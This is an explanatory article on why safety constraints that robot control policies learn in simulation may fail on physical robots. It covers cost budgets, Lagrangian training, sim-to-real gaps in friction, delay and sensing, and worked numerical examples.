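# Transfer of learned safety constraints from simulation to physical robots

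## What it means to learn safety in a simulator

Engineers train a robot's control software in a simulator until it keeps within certain limits, called safety constraints, such as a minimum distance from people or a maximum joint speed. They then run the same software on a physical robot, where the constraints may or may not hold. The difference between how the simulator behaves and how the physical robot and its surroundings behave is called the sim-to-real gap. Every simulator has one because it only approximates physics. Transferring safety constraints is a problem for robot arms, legged robots, drones and small vehicles.

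Most of this software is trained by reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error. At each time step, often a fiftieth of a second, a policy (the learned rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action) outputs a command. The robot moves, and the training program issues a reward, a number that scores progress on the task. Over many attempts, called episodes, the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Failed attempts are part of this process, and a robot learning to walk falls a great many times before it succeeds.

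Those falls can damage a physical robot. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate that training a two-legged robot on the physical machine would take months of continuous operation, with mechanical wear, a growing chance of catastrophic failure and a person standing by for resets. A simulated fall damages nothing, and modern simulators run thousands of robots at once, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. In *SPiDR*, a paper on safe transfer, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for 200 million steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At 50 steps a second, a physical robot would need 46 days without a pause. Simulators can also help robots learn safety by producing, on demand, dangerous disturbances that are rare in ordinary operation but that a robot must survive.

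### Reward, cost and budget

A designer could include safety in the reward by subtracting points for every collision or near miss, but it is hard to choose how many points to subtract. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to squat and found that a well-chosen penalty made an ordinary algorithm about as safe as their constrained one. But the right penalty varied a lot from task to task, and they saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. On a drone task, raising the penalties made training unstable.

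The usual alternative keeps two accounts. Reward measures the task. Cost is a number charged for unsafe states or actions, and the designer sets a cost budget, the most expected cost the policy may run up. The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Write π for the policy, sₜ for the state at step t, aₜ for the action, r for the reward and c for the cost. Then:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

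C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the budget, and the discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less. E is the average over everything random in an episode: where the robot starts, how people move, sensor noise, and any randomness in the policy. A problem may have several costs, each with its own budget.

Suppose the cost function assigns 1 to each step the robot spends within 0.5 m of a person and 0 to every other step, with γ = 0.99. In one episode the robot comes too close at steps 10, 11 and 12. The discounted cost is 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹¹ + 0.99¹², or about 2.69. If the budget is 3 and every episode goes like this one, the policy satisfies its constraint even though the robot comes too close to a person for three consecutive steps in each episode.

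The discount also makes later intrusions count less. If an intrusion begins at step 100, the same budget of 3 allows eight consecutive steps inside the half metre. A designer can avoid this by leaving the discount out of the cost, as He, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*.

### A budget is not a prohibition

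Because the budget applies to the average over episodes, a single episode can contain many more than three bad steps. A robot that stays within half a metre of the person forever has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If a policy keeps well clear in 97 episodes out of 100 and stands beside the person throughout the other three, its expected cost is 3, exactly on budget. Ten test runs would include none of the bad episodes about 74% of the time. A policy can also meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions (*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

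He and colleagues found something similar with a simulated wheeled robot driving among pillars. Each step within 0.5 m of an obstacle added a cost of 1, and coming within 0.4 m counted as a collision and ended the episode. SAC-Lagrangian, a standard method, averaged a cost of only 3.52 per episode but collided in 36% of episodes. This is probably because a collision ends the episode, so a policy that drives straight at a pillar accumulates cost for only a few steps.

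A safety constraint can limit the tail of the cost distribution instead of its mean. One such measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst episodes, for instance the worst tenth. If a policy incurs a cost of 100 in three episodes out of 100 and no cost in the rest, its average cost is 3, which just meets a budget of 3. Its CVaR over the worst tenth is 30, ten times that budget.

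Another option is to bound the probability that the robot ever leaves a safe set of states during an episode. Mestres and colleagues show that a limit on expected cost can enforce this bound. The expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so keeping the undiscounted expected count below 0.01 also keeps the probability of any violation below 1%. The converse is false, since a policy that is unsafe for 100 steps in 1% of episodes has an expected count of 1. Even so, Mestres and colleagues trained with a cumulative cost. The probability constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives only one signal per episode.

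A rule that the robot must never break is stricter than any of these. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the formal verification definition of a safety specification, which is that "something bad should never happen". A violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing the robot does afterwards, in that run or any other, can make up for it. In the CMDP, such a rule corresponds to a budget of zero. If cost is never negative and its average is zero, the policy should never visit a state that incurs any cost, which is how *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) interprets a zero budget.

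Training a policy to meet a budget of d = 0 is difficult. When As and colleagues set the budget to zero for a model race car, their training algorithm failed to find a policy that met it. A policy that did meet it would have no violations in its simulated episodes, but that would not guarantee the safety of a physical car.

### Where the learned safety sits

The most direct approach is to train the policy network so that the actions it outputs already respect the safety limit. For a walking humanoid, Mestres and colleagues required the body to stay at least 0.67 m above the ground and to lean no further than set angles. The trained network then sends position targets to the joints.

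A common way to train such a policy is to attach a price to cost. The algorithm maximises

J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. It alternates two updates. One adjusts the policy to raise this combined score at the current λ. The other adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

with η a small step size. With a budget of 3, a measured cost of 8 and η = 0.01, the multiplier goes up by 0.05, and each unit of cost now takes a little more off the score. If the cost drops below 3, the multiplier comes down again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation, and warns that the two updates can chase each other. The price climbs until the policy turns cautious, then falls until the violations return.

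Several researchers have borrowed from control engineering to damp these swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), for example, adjusts the multiplier with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, though its tests were all in simulation. The basic scheme may also fail to meet the constraint. In *GUARD*, a benchmark of safe learning algorithms, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) note that their Lagrangian method has no theoretical guarantee of doing so.

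The C(π) in the multiplier update is the simulated cost, and this matters for transfer. Once the simulated cost reaches the budget, the multiplier stops rising, and nothing in the training pushes the policy further below the budget. Where speed or directness earns reward, the policy will tend to end up close to the budget. A simulated cost of 2.9 against a budget of 3 then leaves very little room for simulator error.

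Safety can also come from a safety filter, a component separate from the policy that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it rates the action unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues called theirs a shield and designed it to interfere as little as possible. Their example is a car heading for a cliff. The car must brake long before the edge, so the filter has to keep it out of every state from which going over is unavoidable, which requires some model of how the car moves.

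Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shield from a written specification and a simplified model of the environment. Other groups learn the filter in simulation, so the filter has its own sim-to-real gap. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) trained filters for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, then trained them further on 157 trajectories that an operator recorded by steering the physical robot with a remote control.

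Both arrangements assume a way to tell a hazard from a harmless scene. This is simple with a laser scanner and a distance threshold, but much harder when the hazard is a bag about to spill. In that case, part of the learned safety is in a perception module that classifies scenes as hazardous or harmless. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats the constraint as a classification problem. A network compresses camera images into an internal code, called a latent, and a classifier labels some regions of the space of latents as failures. With a filter built on this network and classifier, a robot arm could avoid spilling the contents of a bag.

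The weak point is the information lost in compression. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that if a safe scene and an unsafe one end up with the same code, the filter must treat them alike. The filter then can't refuse the unsafe scene without also refusing the safe one.

These parts need not transfer equally well, and engineers can handle them separately. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a system for robot arms in which a risk predictor estimates danger from camera images and a decision network controls when the arm backs up to an earlier safe position. The researchers retrained the predictor on labelled photographs from the real workspace and used the decision network from simulation unchanged. The decision network receives only four categories of risk, not pixels, so a change in lighting or texture affects it only through the predictor's mistakes.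 Hazards fell by about 78% on average over three physical tasks, with 25 runs of each, and the arms completed their tasks about as often as before.

### Leaving the simulator

A policy π has an expected cost C_sim(π) in the simulator and C_real(π) on the robot. Training can measure and limit only C_sim(π), but the safety requirement is C_real(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. Zero-shot transfer means running a simulation-trained policy on the robot with no further training on real data. SafeLoop used zero-shot transfer for its decision network but not for its risk predictor.

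The term covers training, and engineers may still have learned something from the robot. For example, the method of As and colleagues has a setting for how cautious the policy should be. They choose it by starting with a cautious value and relaxing it over successive trials on the hardware.

Before any hardware trial, researchers often run a sim-to-sim test, in which a policy trained in one simulator runs in a different one that stands in for reality. In one such test, As and colleagues trained a race car policy on a simplified vehicle model that leaves out the interaction between tyre and ground, then tested it on a model with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. In other tasks, they changed a quantity that training had held fixed, such as pole length or floor friction. Ordinary policies exceeded the safety limit on all six tasks, including policies trained with domain randomization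 (training across many simulators with varied settings).

A test like this is easy to repeat and measures the cost precisely without putting anyone at risk. However, it covers only the differences someone thought to build into the second simulator.

On hardware, a transferred policy can fail at its task, violate its constraint, or do both. He and colleagues ran their policy in 500 trials on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. It reached the goal in 90.0% of them, against 98.3% in simulation, and collided in 8.0%, against 1.7%. A collision both fails the task and violates the constraint. The remaining 2% presumably ran out of time without hitting anything, which is only a task failure. A run that crossed the half-metre line and still reached the goal counts as a success. It would violate a hard limit at that distance even if the robot touched nothing, but it might be acceptable under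 a budget. Anyone claiming that a constraint transferred therefore has to state which kind of constraint it was.

This section is about safety violations, whether or not the robot also fails its task. Stopping safely short of the goal is a different problem, and it is the one the standard measure of transfer is meant to capture. Aljalbout and colleagues define this measure, the performance gap, as the difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and in the real world, with no term for the cost of violations.

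As and colleagues trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 to follow walking commands, with a limit on the number of steps on which any joint entered the outermost part of its range. Policies trained with plain domain randomization stayed within the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the robot. Their reward dropped on the robot by about as much as that of the policies that stayed within the limit, so reward alone would not have revealed the violation.

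## Where simulators and physical robots differ

A safety constraint that held in simulation can fail on the physical robot when something the policy depended on is different there. The difference may be in the sensor readings, the computer's response time, how the motors carry out commands, or how the world reacts. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the sim-to-real gap as many smaller gaps with separate causes, and say that treating it as a single gap is a common misconception. Each cause can lead the robot to violate different limits. A slippery floor lengthens the braking distance, while an overheated motor can leave a walking robot unable to hold itself up.

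### Contact and friction

Real surfaces deform when they touch, and the friction between them varies with sliding speed. Contact can also switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Computing all this would slow training, so simulators use simpler models, such as contact at single points, or springs and dampers between the bodies.

For a wheeled robot, the most important number is often the friction coefficient μ, which is the largest friction force the floor can supply divided by the force pressing the wheels against it. On a level floor the robot can't slow down faster than μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². From a speed v it therefore needs a braking distance of at least

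v² / (2μg)

A robot braking from 2 m/s needs about 0.25 m to stop on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and about 0.51 m if the coefficient is 0.4. If a policy is trained on a simulated floor with a coefficient of 0.8 and rewarded for arriving quickly, it will tend to learn to brake at the last safe moment, 0.25 m before an obstacle. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.4, the robot loses only half its kinetic energy over that distance and hits the obstacle at 1.4 m/s.

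Engineers can measure friction, at least for a particular floor on a particular day. In *The Open Ant* (2026), Lupu, Spieler and colleagues describe a small four-legged robot with a matching simulation. They placed the robot on a tilted plate of the floor material and measured a friction coefficient of 0.6. With that coefficient, the wheeled robot would have a braking distance of 0.34 m.

Too much simulated friction is dangerous for a braking robot, but too little can also be a problem. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulators often underestimate friction, so the policy's motor commands are too weak to get the robot moving. This is hazardous when a robot arm should be backing away from someone's hand.

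Simulators predict some kinds of motion much better than others. In a 2019 experiment described by Muratore and colleagues, Collins and colleagues tracked a physical robot with motion-capture cameras and compared its positions with the predictions of several physics engines. The engines were accurate for the robot's own controlled movement but did worse when it interacted dynamically with an object. Physics engines have since changed, and Muratore and colleagues warn that such comparisons go out of date quickly. Even so, the result suggests that a limit on where an arm may move in free space should transfer more easily than a limit on how hard it may push.

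### Motors, gears and heat

In most simulators, a motor immediately delivers exactly the commanded torque. A real motor lags, and very small commands may produce no movement at all. Gears add backlash, which is play between the teeth. The manufacturer's controller, which sits between the policy and the motor, may also smooth or cap commands in ways the robot's owner can't inspect. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robot arms and hands, lists actuator delay, backlash and torque saturation (the point at which a motor can push no harder) among the effects that simulators only partly capture.

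Differences between simulators and physical robots most directly affect limits on joint position, speed and acceleration. If a joint is meant to stop just inside its permitted range, a small overshoot takes it outside. Smoothness may not transfer either. *Faster and Better?* (2026) compared the acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of executed movements in simulation and on a physical robot. An advantage in smoothness in simulation did not necessarily carry over to the robot, possibly because the low-level motor controllers differed.

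Batteries are another source of error, and simulators rarely model them. A motor's maximum torque scales with the battery's voltage, which drops under load and as the battery ages. A robot that needs full knee torque to catch itself after a stumble may succeed on a fresh battery but fall on a depleted one.

A simulated motor without a thermal model can hold a load indefinitely, but a physical motor can overheat, shut down and lose all its torque. Lupu and colleagues built a cheaper version of their robot whose knee motors have a nominal torque of 0.28 newton metres, although they estimate that walking requires about 0.54. In a deliberately extreme stress test, they loaded the robot until its joints stalled and kept commanding the legs to push. One knee motor reached its 72°C cut-off after about 30 minutes and shut down.

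### Delay

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) points out that in most simulators an action takes effect instantly. A physical robot keeps moving while the sensor takes a reading, the computer processes it and runs the policy, and the command reaches the motor. At 2 m/s, a delay of 100 ms adds 0.20 m to the stopping distance.

The table shows what happens to the policy that learned to brake 0.25 m before the obstacle.

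| Friction coefficient | Delay | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (as simulated) | none | 0.25 m | 0 |
| 0.4 | none | 0.51 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 0.8 | 100 ms | 0.45 m | 1.8 m/s |
| 0.4 | 100 ms | 0.71 m | 1.9 m/s |

The delay adds less stopping distance than the slippery floor but causes a harder collision, because the robot covers most of the last quarter metre at full speed before the brakes act.

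The time the policy takes to compute is only part of the delay between observing and acting. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) distinguishes latency (the time from an observation to a finished decision) from observation age (the time from the observation to the moment the robot acts on it). The two can differ a lot when a policy issues several actions at once. If it plans ten actions from one camera image and the robot executes 50 actions per second, the tenth starts 0.18 s after the first and relies on information that is 0.18 s older. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 0.36 m in that time.

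Averages hide the worst cases. For this reason Gao and colleagues state the timing requirement as a probability:

Pr[ L > D ] < p

where L is the total delay from sensor to motor, D is the physical deadline and p is the acceptable chance of missing it. A one-in-a-thousand chance sounds small, but at 50 decisions a second it means a late response every 20 seconds on average.

Gao and colleagues also describe an experiment in which delay seems to have lowered a physical robot's success rate. The developers of OpenVLA, a model that controls robot arms from images and instructions, stored its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. With 4-bit weights, it succeeded in 71.9% of trials, about the same as at full precision. With 8-bit weights, which are more precise than 4-bit ones, it succeeded in only 58.1%. The developers attributed this drop to the 8-bit version's slower computation.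 Each figure comes from 80 trials and measures task success, not how often the arm broke safety limits.

Communication links lose messages as well as delay them. Engineers often add a mechanism that gradually stops the robot if messages fail to arrive, or a virtual wall that the robot may not cross. Simulators seldom include either. The policy can then encounter situations that were absent from training, such as the robot slowing down while the policy is still commanding it to walk. These safety precautions therefore widen the sim-to-real gap.

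### Cameras, lidar and other sensors

A simulated lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) usually casts straight rays from the sensor and reports where they meet a surface. A real lidar's return also depends on the surface's material and the angle of the beam. Real depth cameras lose parts of the image on shiny or transparent surfaces. If the software treats missing depth as empty space, a glass door looks like an opening.

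Simulators often add random noise to sensor readings, but the error is typically independent from one reading to the next. Real sensor errors tend to persist across readings and to depend on temperature, motion and the surface in view. This difference can cause a robot to violate a distance limit. Suppose a robot must stay 0.5 m from people and its policy has learned to keep an extra margin of 2 cm. If each reading has an independent error of about 3 cm, averaging nine readings reduces the error to about 1 cm, and the margin is usually enough. If the sensor instead reads 3 cm too far every time, averaging doesn't help, and the robot is 0.49 m from the person when it measures 0.52 m.

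A rule about how far a humanoid robot may lean relies on an inertial sensor, which measures rotation and acceleration. Estimates based on such sensors drift over time.

### People, objects and terrain

Simulated people usually follow set movement patterns or react to the robot in simple ways. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit this. For example, if simulated people always step aside, a policy can drive the robot straight at them without getting too close, but a real person looking at a phone may not step aside.

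Simulated rooms and objects are also simpler than real ones, with cleaner layouts and coarser shapes. If a real table is slightly higher than its model, an ordinary reaching movement can cause a collision. Simulators sometimes omit a whole mechanism. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which robots opening office drawers keep stalling at one site, because the real drawers have a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. In the example the robots only fail at the task, but a policy that responds to a stall by pulling harder could exceed a force limit.

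Walking robots meet unmodelled terrain, such as loose debris and patches of ground with different friction. Drones meet turbulence, which simplified models can't fully reproduce. A drone that keeps a safe distance from a wall in still air may not keep it in a gust.

### Wear and differences between copies

Unlike a simulated robot, a physical robot wears with use. The Open Ant gradually wore holes in its feet, and its walking ground the fibreboard floor into a fine dust that changed the friction. Lupu and colleagues fitted the feet with plastic socks, but a friction coefficient measured before the walking may be wrong afterwards. Joints also loosen and materials lose stiffness. A robot can therefore pass its safety tests when new and break the same limits months later with the same policy.

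Two robots built to the same design also differ, because manufacturing tolerances vary and people make assembly mistakes. When a leg of one Open Ant broke during an experiment, the researchers noticed a missing screw, which may have changed how the leg carried its load. Careful measurements of one robot improve the simulator's match to that robot, but may be less accurate for another robot of the same design.

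### How training finds the simulator's errors

Training selects policies by their simulated results, so simulator errors affect some policies more than others, which makes it harder to correct for them with a fixed margin. When an error makes a harmless action look dangerous, the policy learns to avoid that action and loses some reward. A dangerous shortcut that wrongly looks safe earns high reward with little constraint violation in simulation, so training favors policies that take it.

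Suppose 100 policies each have a real expected cost of 5, against a budget of 3, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single policy has only about a 2% chance of appearing to meet the budget, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 90%. If an engineer picks the policy with the lowest simulated cost, that simulated cost will be about 2.5 on average, while the real cost will still be 5.

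Errors in a physics engine are correlated across similar policies, so the algorithm can move towards a flaw step by step.

Muratore and colleagues call the general effect simulation optimisation bias. It is always optimistic, and on average it shrinks as the number of varied simulators used in training grows. That result assumes that the real robot comes from the same distribution as the simulators, which isn't true if every simulator lacks a mechanism that the real robot has. Muratore and colleagues credit Koos and colleagues with hypothesising in 2010 that the best-scoring solutions in simulation often rely on whatever the simulator models badly.

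In early experiments by Lupu and colleagues, the training algorithm produced policies that jittered the robot's feet very rapidly. This moved the robot forward in simulation and earned a high reward, but it did not work on the physical robot. The researchers then sent high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and adjusted the softness and damping of the contact model until the robot no longer slid along the floor. This test is sensible, but researchers can only use it for a flaw they already know about.

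*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a simulated robotic fish. When the policy controlled the motor directly, it commanded a rapid oscillation that the physical motor does not reproduce. The researchers instead let the policy adjust only a few parameters of a swimming gait, so the simulator only had to be accurate for the motions those parameters could produce. They never ran the unrestricted policy on the physical fish, so how badly it would have transferred is unknown.

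In these two cases the flaw inflated the reward, but in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) it hid the risk of falling. The simulators were neural networks trained on recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and they predicted held-out recordings accurately. But none of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. Policies trained inside the simplest of these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 test episodes outside it. They had also moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a reference policy. A constraint against falling would have looked almost perfectly satisfied in training, only because the simulator could hardly represent a fall.

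Conventional physics engines can also hide unsafe behavior. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, audited five simulated benchmarks for robot arms and found objects that stayed stuck to an open gripper. A policy that loosens its grip too early would not drop such an object, so it could satisfy a rule against dropping objects only because of the simulator's error.

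*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) claims that a reinforcement learning algorithm will "inevitably discover and *exploit* the tiniest inaccuracies" in a simulator, which is probably too strong. After Lupu and colleagues corrected their contact model, all ten simulation-trained policies they ran on the robot walked in the right direction. However, the fastest policy in simulation was only the sixth fastest on hardware. Engineers normally choose the policy that performs best in simulation, and here that would have missed the best one on hardware. The same could happen to an engineer who chooses the policy with the lowest simulated cost.

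### Safety signals that exist only in simulation

A training program that penalizes a robot for coming too close to a person needs the distance between them. In a simulator, the program can read the exact positions of both bodies from memory, along with every contact and its force. A physical robot has to estimate these from its sensors, and it can't measure some of them at all.

Simulators can provide measurements that are difficult to obtain on hardware. Lupu and colleagues based their physical robot on the Gymnasium Ant, a popular simulated robot. The simulated Ant's observations have 105 dimensions, including the external forces on each part of the body, and its reward has an optional penalty for large contact forces. The physical version's observations have 24 dimensions and leave out contact forces because these are difficult to obtain. A designer could use the penalty to train the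 simulated robot to step gently, but could not directly compute the same penalty on the physical one.

A policy trained on exact distances or forces from a simulator will lack those inputs on the physical robot or receive only noisy estimates of them. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of grasping with robot hands, names this as one of its main obstacles, since simulations often supply exact object positions and joint angles, whereas real systems infer them from imperfect cameras and sensors. A safety filter that needs the distance to decide when to step in has the same problem.

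The third place, which is easier to overlook, is in counting violations, because engineers need the exact signal for this even if the policy never uses it. The requirement C_real(π) ≤ d refers to a real cost that nobody can observe directly. If the robot's only distance sensor reads 3 cm too far, the log will show 0.52 m and no violation when the robot was actually at 0.49 m, inside the half-metre limit. An independent measurement, such as motion capture, would reveal the error, but few places where robots work have one.

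The simulator's exact values also describe only its own simplified world. To save time, simulators check for collisions only at intervals and use simple shapes in place of the real ones. If the simple shape omits a cable that sticks out 3 cm from an arm, distances measured from that side are up to 3 cm too large. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 4 cm between checks made every 20 ms. Simulators can also register false contacts, which in the audit by Zhou and colleagues threw objects out of place after the policy had put them down correctly.

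### Measuring each gap separately

A single success rate is little help in finding the cause of a failure. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) warns that the same high-level metric can hide different simulator errors. Gao and colleagues recommend separately reporting the gaps in observation (what the sensors report), dynamics (how the robot and its surroundings move) and actuation (what the motors do with a command). The Shanghai monograph groups motors with dynamics and adds two gaps, one for situations that training never covered and one for measures of success that don't match real success. For example, a part might reach the right depth in simulation but not hold in a real fixture.

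The braking robot shows why the separation is useful. Suppose that instead of running three separate tests, an engineer measures only the total stopping distance from 2 m/s, which is 0.71 m, and lowers the simulator's friction until it matches. The simulator then has a friction coefficient of 0.29 and no delay, while the true values are 0.4 and 100 ms. It is right at 2 m/s, but at 1 m/s it predicts a stop in 0.18 m when the real robot needs 0.23 m. A policy trained in this simulator would still hit obstacles at low speed.

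| Gap | Test on the robot | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Park at known distances from the obstacle and compare the sensor readings | No error |
| Actuation | Time the interval between the brake command and the first loss of speed | 100 ms, which adds 0.20 m at 2 m/s |
| Dynamics | Measure the deceleration once the brakes act | 3.9 m/s² instead of 7.8, which adds 0.25 m at 2 m/s |

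Lupu and colleagues measured the stiffness of the joints by pressing a leg down on a kitchen scale. They also commanded regular back-and-forth movements, compared them with the response, and found that the cheaper motor ran one time step late. They had not yet added that delay to the simulation when they published.

A more general test is to replay a recording. Engineers log the commands and states of a real run, feed the same commands to the simulator and compare the two. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error over T steps as

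(1/T) Σₜ ‖ sₜ(sim) − sₜ(real) ‖²

Comparing a simulator's predictions with recorded robot data takes little effort and is fairly safe, because it doesn't require running a new policy on the robot. But the error averaged over all steps and all parts of the state can be small even when the one distance that matters for safety is badly wrong for half a second. Engineers can address this by computing the error separately for the quantity that the constraint limits, and by checking the maximum error as well as the mean.

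Replay also reveals errors only in recorded motions. The Shanghai monograph notes that a grasp that never slips provides little information about sliding friction, and a log of gentle driving provides equally little about emergency braking. To learn how a robot behaves near a safety limit, engineers have to take it there under controlled conditions, for instance by making it brake hard as it approaches a foam block.

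## Why small simulator errors can break a safety limit

If a policy earns 2% less reward on the robot than in simulation, it does its task slightly worse, which may not matter. A safety limit is different because a small increase in cost can break it. A 2% increase is harmless for a policy at half its cost budget, but it puts a policy at 99% of its budget over the limit. Training tends to produce policies close to the limit, and the events that push them over it are often too rare to change the average reward much.

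### Training uses up the budget

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) includes a test case with a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. The runner receives a reward for forward speed and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step above 3.21 m/s. A second simulation stands in for reality, with motors 10 to 30% stronger than those in training. If a policy has learned to run at a steady 3.20 m/s and the stronger motors make it 5% faster, it runs at 3.36 m/s and incurs a cost at every time step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected cost rises from 0 to 100, against a budget of 5, while its reward for speed rises by 5%.

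An ideal training algorithm would also use the 5 units of budget, leaving even less room for error. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for problems with finitely many states and actions. If every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the budget, then the best policy that stays within it has an expected cost of exactly d.

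The proof mixes policies. Suppose a delivery robot must keep its expected cost within a limit of 3. Its cautious policy has an average reward of 80 and a cost of 1, and its fast policy has a reward of 100 and a cost of 11. If the robot picks the fast policy at random in 20% of episodes and the cautious one in the rest, its expected cost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. Its expected reward is 84, which is better than the cautious policy's 80. The same method improves any policy whose cost is below the limit, so the best policy's cost is exactly at the limit. If the simulator underestimates cost by even 1%, that policy exceeds the limit on the physical robot.

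*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls a problem "tempting" when some unsafe policies earn more reward than any safe one. By definition, any behaviour that earns more than the best safe policy must break the limit. Liu and colleagues used this to design an attack that alters the robot's sensor readings to maximise its reward. If the attack raises the reward of an optimal policy, it also pushes the safety cost over the limit, and an operator who watches only the reward sees nothing wrong. Ordinary sensor errors aren't chosen by an attacker and will often do less damage, but an operator still can't rely on a drop in reward as a warning.

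In practice, many algorithms stop short of the limit. Fan and colleagues compared their own method with two existing ones on a simulated navigation task. The existing methods settled well below the limit, while the new one stayed close to it and earned the highest reward. They treat unused budget as a missed opportunity, which makes sense if the policy will stay in the simulator. If it will run on a robot, the unused budget also leaves room for simulator error, so an algorithm that scores better in simulation may be more likely to break the limit on hardware.

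### Training seldom visits the states that matter

Suppose a walking robot trips in 1% of its ten-second episodes and takes half a second to recover or fall, so trips take up only 0.05% of its time. In simulation it recovers from 90% of its trips, so it falls in 0.1% of episodes. The physical robot's foot slips a little more when it lands at an angle, and the robot recovers from only half of its trips. It now falls in 0.5% of episodes, five times as often as in simulation, but the share of episodes without a fall drops only from 99.9% to 99.5%.

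The policy has also had little practice at recovering from trips, and it gets less as training goes on because it trips less often. Recordings of the robot also contain few trips, since 99.95% of a typical recording would be ordinary walking.

Simulators may also be least reliable in these states. As and colleagues varied a simulator's physical settings and compared the resulting predictions of a four-legged robot's next state. In the trajectory they illustrate, the predictions disagreed sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over. This is only one trajectory, but the pattern is plausible because stumbles involve sudden contacts at unusual angles, where a small difference in friction or timing can determine whether the foot holds.

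### A small change in the average can hide many bad episodes

The policy described earlier just meets a budget of 3 by incurring a cost of 100 in 3% of episodes and none in the rest. If those costly episodes become slightly more common on the physical robot, at 5%, the expected cost rises to 5, two-thirds over the budget. If a costly episode earns no reward and any other episode earns 100, the average reward falls only from 97 to 95.

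When a budget limits only the average cost, the best policy may mix rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent overcaution, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. They trained an agent with such a budget in a simulated car navigation task. Its mean cost was slightly below the budget, but single episodes often exceeded it, sometimes costing more than twice the budget.

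Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a version that penalises only the part of an episode's cost above the budget, so episodes under the budget can't offset those over it. On the same task, this nearly eliminated the expected excess, with a relatively small loss of reward. These results come only from simulation, so they don't establish how much of that reduction would carry over to hardware.

Rare, high-cost episodes also make the simulated cost hard to measure. If 3% of episodes are bad, a batch of 64 contains none of them about 14% of the time. The training program then measures a cost of zero and lowers λ, the weight it puts on cost. Running thousands of episodes at once largely solves this problem, but it can't correct a simulator in which bad episodes are too rare.

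### How far apart simulated and real cost can be

There is a standard upper limit on the difference between C_sim(π) and C_real(π). It relies on the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions p and q over possible outcomes x, it is

D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ | p(x) − q(x) |

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. Suppose a foot grips with probability 0.99 and slips with probability 0.01 in the simulator, but the real probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. The distance is then ½ (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. If a quantity always lies between 0 and M, its averages under p and q differ by at most M × D_TV(p, q).

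The derivation assumes that the cost function is the same in simulation and reality, and that the cost at each step is between 0 and c_max. Simulation and reality may differ in where the robot starts and in how it moves from one state to the next.

From any state, the discounted cost still to come is at most c_max + γc_max + γ²c_max + …, which adds up to

M = c_max/(1 − γ)

If the distributions of starting states are a distance ε₀ apart, this mismatch changes the expected cost by at most Mε₀.

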